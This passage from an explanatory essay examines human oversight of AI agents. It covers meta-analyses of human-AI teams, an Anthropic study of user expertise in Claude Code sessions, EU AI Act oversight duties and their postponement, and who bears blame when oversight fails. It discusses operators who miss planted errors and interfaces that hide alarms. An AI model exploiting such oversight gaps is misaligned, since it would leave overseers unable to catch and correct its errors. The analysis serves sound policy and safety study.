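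Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong.

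These findings apply only partly to agents. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final choice. Agent 2's proposal at 02:09 looks much like that. But the participants usually faced a single question they could answer unaided, while the operator couldn't do six agents' work alone. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI can do without the other.

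Average performance is also the wrong standard when some errors are much worse than others, as in the earlier example of 200 router changes. An overseer who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having if they stop the change that would cut off a town.

Still, given this pattern, if agents become better than operators at diagnosing outages, an operator who reconsiders each diagnosis may do more harm than good. The operator could contribute more by supplying facts the agents lack, for example by calling the building to ask about the power.

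Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. In the later analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers call this result exploratory. The 2024 analysis contained only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could be due to chance. Sterz and colleagues describe a related design in which software narrows the options to a set that very probably contains the right one. The software acts alone if one option remains and otherwise asks a person to choose from the set. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

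### What the overseer knows

If people help mainly where they are good at the task, an overseer's knowledge should matter a lot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this for agents, analyzing about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's apparent expertise at the task, and judged whether the session succeeded. A "verified" success also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. The figures below compare sessions that involved similar work.

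| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up without any code after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so deep mastery of the subject seems to add only a little to the benefit of a working knowledge.

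Expertise here depends on the task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. People outside software jobs had verified successes almost as often as people in them (26% versus 30%). At the network desk, seniority may therefore matter less than knowing the city's routes and which buildings run on batteries.

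The analysis has a serious weakness because its expertise and success ratings come from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that goes smoothly for other reasons could make its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code, and a session would still count as a success if it contained an error that neither the tests nor the user caught. The figures show that knowledgeable users get more out of an agent, but they don't measure how many of its mistakes those users catch.

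Experts also give themselves more to check, because each of their instructions set off more than twice as many actions as a novice's and produced about five times as much text. A planted-error test could show whether expertise makes up for the extra checking, if the team reported results separately for equipment each operator knows well and equipment they don't.

### What Article 14 requires

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This includes providing "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

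As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

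According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must also give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In most cases, it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The list matches the four conditions fairly well, except for fitting intentions, which Sterz and colleagues say have little direct equivalent in the text. They also point out that the list covers understanding a system's output but not its input. This gap matters for agent 1's note, where the fault lies in which alarms the agent loaded. The words "safe state" are useful, though, because they would make it hard to defend a stop button that leaves the main route down.

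It is unclear how a company would prove compliance with Article 14. It could print a warning about automation bias on every screen and argue that its operators remain aware of the bias, although people may follow a machine even after a warning. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias, as a challenge. Testing whether operators catch planted errors would provide far better evidence than a warning, but Article 14 neither mentions such a test nor sets a minimum detection rate.

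These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

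Even then, Article 14 may not cover the network desk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly protects people or property from physical harm and is used by an operator that a member state has identified as critical. The draft would exclude software that manages trouble tickets or optimises a network. Its examples don't include agents that change live routers, but it would probably exclude them too, because their main purpose is to keep customers connected. The draft isn't binding, and the Commission may change it.

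Under the guidelines, a provider can't escape the high-risk class simply by requiring a human to take part. It also can't do so by dividing the work among linked agents, which count as one system if they together serve a high-risk purpose.

### Who takes the blame

Requiring a human overseer could make matters worse if the person can't do the job. In a 2019 paper, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her comparison with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, which protects the people inside. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the organisation that built or bought the system.

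The operator at the network desk is in that position. The log will show who approved agent 2's change, but it may not show that the company assigned one person to supervise six agents and put the power alarm in a trace nobody had time to open.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed about 40 such policies. He found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask. Sterz and colleagues report the criticism that human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. An official who might have rejected an unreliable algorithm can accept it because a person will check the results. Green argues that institutions should show that people can perform the oversight before relying on it.

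Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and doesn't justify giving up on oversight. In some studies people caught automated systems' errors, and research has identified conditions that help them do so. The Straits Times column makes a similar point about aviation, where pilots train on how automation fails and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. But most companies are likely to give someone who approves agents' actions far less training than a pilot gets.

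The four conditions also affect who deserves blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So an operator who couldn't reasonably have known about the power alarm is not responsible for missing it. Managers who knew that the interface hid such alarms and could have fixed it may be responsible. Sterz and colleagues warn against equating moral responsibility with legal responsibility, and a court or an employer may still blame the operator.

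If a company's tests show that its operators catch about 30% of planted errors, it can't plausibly claim that their approval made the agents safe. If it keeps running the agents the same way, its managers have knowingly accepted that operators will miss about 70% of such errors, and the test report will show when they did so. A company that fears this might prefer not to test at all, which is a good reason for regulators or customers to ask for the results.
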